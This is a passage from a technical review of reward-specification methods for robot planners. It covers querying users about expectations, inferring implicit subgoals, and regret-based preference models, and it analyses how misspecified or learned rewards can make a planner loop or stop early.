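Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with a simulated user who was wrong about details such as the position of obstacles. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

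| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the simplified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Their own algorithm is guaranteed by design to violate no expectations, provided that the user's answers and both models are right. An older method that also queries the user solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

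The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because it used a simplified version of that method. This version skipped the inference over possible rewards and gave a high reward to every state on one list and a negative reward to every state on the other. It also had less information because it could not ask questions. The violations therefore show the harm done by treating every guess about the user as true, and do not measure how well the original method would have done.

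The guarantee is also weaker than a designer might assume. The expectation for a goal state is only that the robot visits it with a frequency above 0, so a policy that reaches it in one run in a hundred qualifies. As printed, the last linear program requires a frequency of at least 0, which every policy meets. The minimum should be positive, and because visits are discounted, the right value depends on how many steps away the goal is. With γ = 0.9, one certain visit after ten steps counts as only 0.35.

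The procedure can also fail to detect a loop. Suppose the user understands the corridor perfectly but doesn't realise that a checkpoint bonus of 3 makes shuttling optimal. No optimal policy visits the door, so step 1 lists it as a place to avoid. Every optimal policy visits the start and the checkpoint, so step 2 lists both as required. Shuttling satisfies both lists, so the robot shuttles without asking a question and never delivers anything.

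The algorithm fails here because it assumes users can work out the optimal policy in their own model. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that people may be unable to do this and describe an extension for users who reason imperfectly. The experiments did not test the method on rewards written by people.

### Subgoals that seemed too obvious to mention

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to declared goals. For example, a tourist asks a robot for a route to a museum and expects to walk through the city centre, which they want to see. They don't mention the centre because they think every route passes through it. The robot knows about the metro and takes the tourist by metro instead.

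A *bottleneck* is a place that every successful route must pass through. The robot finds the bottlenecks in each model that the user might have, treats them as possible subgoals and tries to visit them all. If it can't visit them all, it first asks about the ones it can't reach. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions.

The state records which subgoals the robot has visited, and the planner gives a reward only when the robot reaches the final goal after visiting all of them. This is safer than giving a bonus at each subgoal, because the robot earns nothing by returning to a subgoal or stopping at one.

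On 8 × 8 grids, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average. Asking about every bottleneck took 11.6 questions in three of the four kinds of grid world and 3.2 in the fourth.

In a user study, 54 people compared a robot that asked one selected question with a robot that asked about everything. Each robot questioned them and then carried out a task while they watched. Afterward, 37 people said they would buy the robot that asked one question and 17 chose the other, a significant difference (p = 0.009). This result is unsurprising for the 28 people in the tourist scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions.

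A more serious problem is that the method assumes users always answer correctly, but only 68% of participants' answers matched the best way to carry out the task. On a question about loading coffee beans, nearly all the answers failed to match. Tulli and colleagues interpret the mismatches as evidence that people's picture of a task differs from the robot's, which is the reason for asking questions. But if people answer from a mistaken picture, their answers may also give the planner wrong information.

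### How people choose between clips

In many methods, people watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, rather than answering direct questions about rewards or states. A program then fits a reward function to these choices, using a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the program can learn the wrong reward no matter how many choices it is given.

In the usual model, people compare *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, here meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of optimal.

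Suppose a robot is five steps from the door, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. But the second clip leaves the robot seven steps from the door, for a total cost of 9 instead of 5. Its regret is 4, while the first clip's is 0. With the standard formula for noisy choices, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip with probability

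1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98

In tests, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the partial-return model did. The rewards learned with it also produced policies that better matched the intended task.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Ađalgeirsson and colleagues examined what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program then learns each action's *advantage*, which is the return from taking that action minus the return from acting optimally. In the example, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. They found that using these numbers as rewards does little harm if the program avoids one specific pitfall, because the result is a heavily shaped reward.

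A planner can still loop or stop early when its rewards are learned from comparisons between clips of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so the program can't infer the constant from the choices. If it happens to add 1.5, a step towards the door earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5. The robot then gains 1 each time it steps back and forth, and never reaches the door.

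A large enough negative constant can cause early stopping instead, just as it can with hand-written rewards.

Several remedies follow from these results, each with its own limit:

- **Choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.** Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this simpler and more appropriate than using advantages as rewards. A constant can't affect the choice, because it raises every action equally. But the advantages depend on where the door is, so they become wrong if someone moves it.
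- **Compare whole runs.** For two runs that start in the same state and end in terminal states, with no randomness in the environment, the two models make the same predictions. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also uses rankings of runs. But an endless loop has no terminal state, so a designer has to include unfinished runs deliberately.
- **Change how people choose.** *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people, and designing the questions, so that their choices fit the model that the program uses. This helps the program recover the reward, but people can still only judge the behaviour that they see.

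The last limit matters even if the model of human choice is perfect, because a planner searches all policies, including ones that nobody has seen in a clip. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed at the top of a ladder because a reward learned from human feedback made that worthwhile. A designer could respond by showing people the planner's current optimal plan, adding their judgements to the data and planning again. This would reveal a loop as soon as it became optimal, though each correction might make another unwanted plan optimal.

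### Which experiments would have detected a loop

None of these studies reports loops or early stopping as a separate result.

| Study | Source of the answers or rewards | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | simulation | regret and number of questions |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | simulation | runs that touched lava |
| Ratner and colleagues | people who saw the intended path | regret, time and ease of use |
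| Mechergui and Sreedharan | simulation | questions, time and violated expectations |
| Tulli and colleagues | simulation, and 54 people in the user study | number of questions, and which robot people would buy |
| *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* | people who compared clips | predicted choices and quality of learned policies |

Some of the measures would reflect a loop but not distinguish it from other problems. A robot can have high regret because it circles forever or because it takes a poor route. Similarly, it can violate an expectation by never reaching its goal or by reaching it through a forbidden state.

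Researchers using an exact planner could separate these cases with little extra work by computing the probability that each policy in a finite MDP reaches the goal, enters a failure state or continues forever. For example, they could do this for the rewards from Ratner and colleagues' participants to find out whether writing one reward per environment prevents loops or mainly improves the choice of route.
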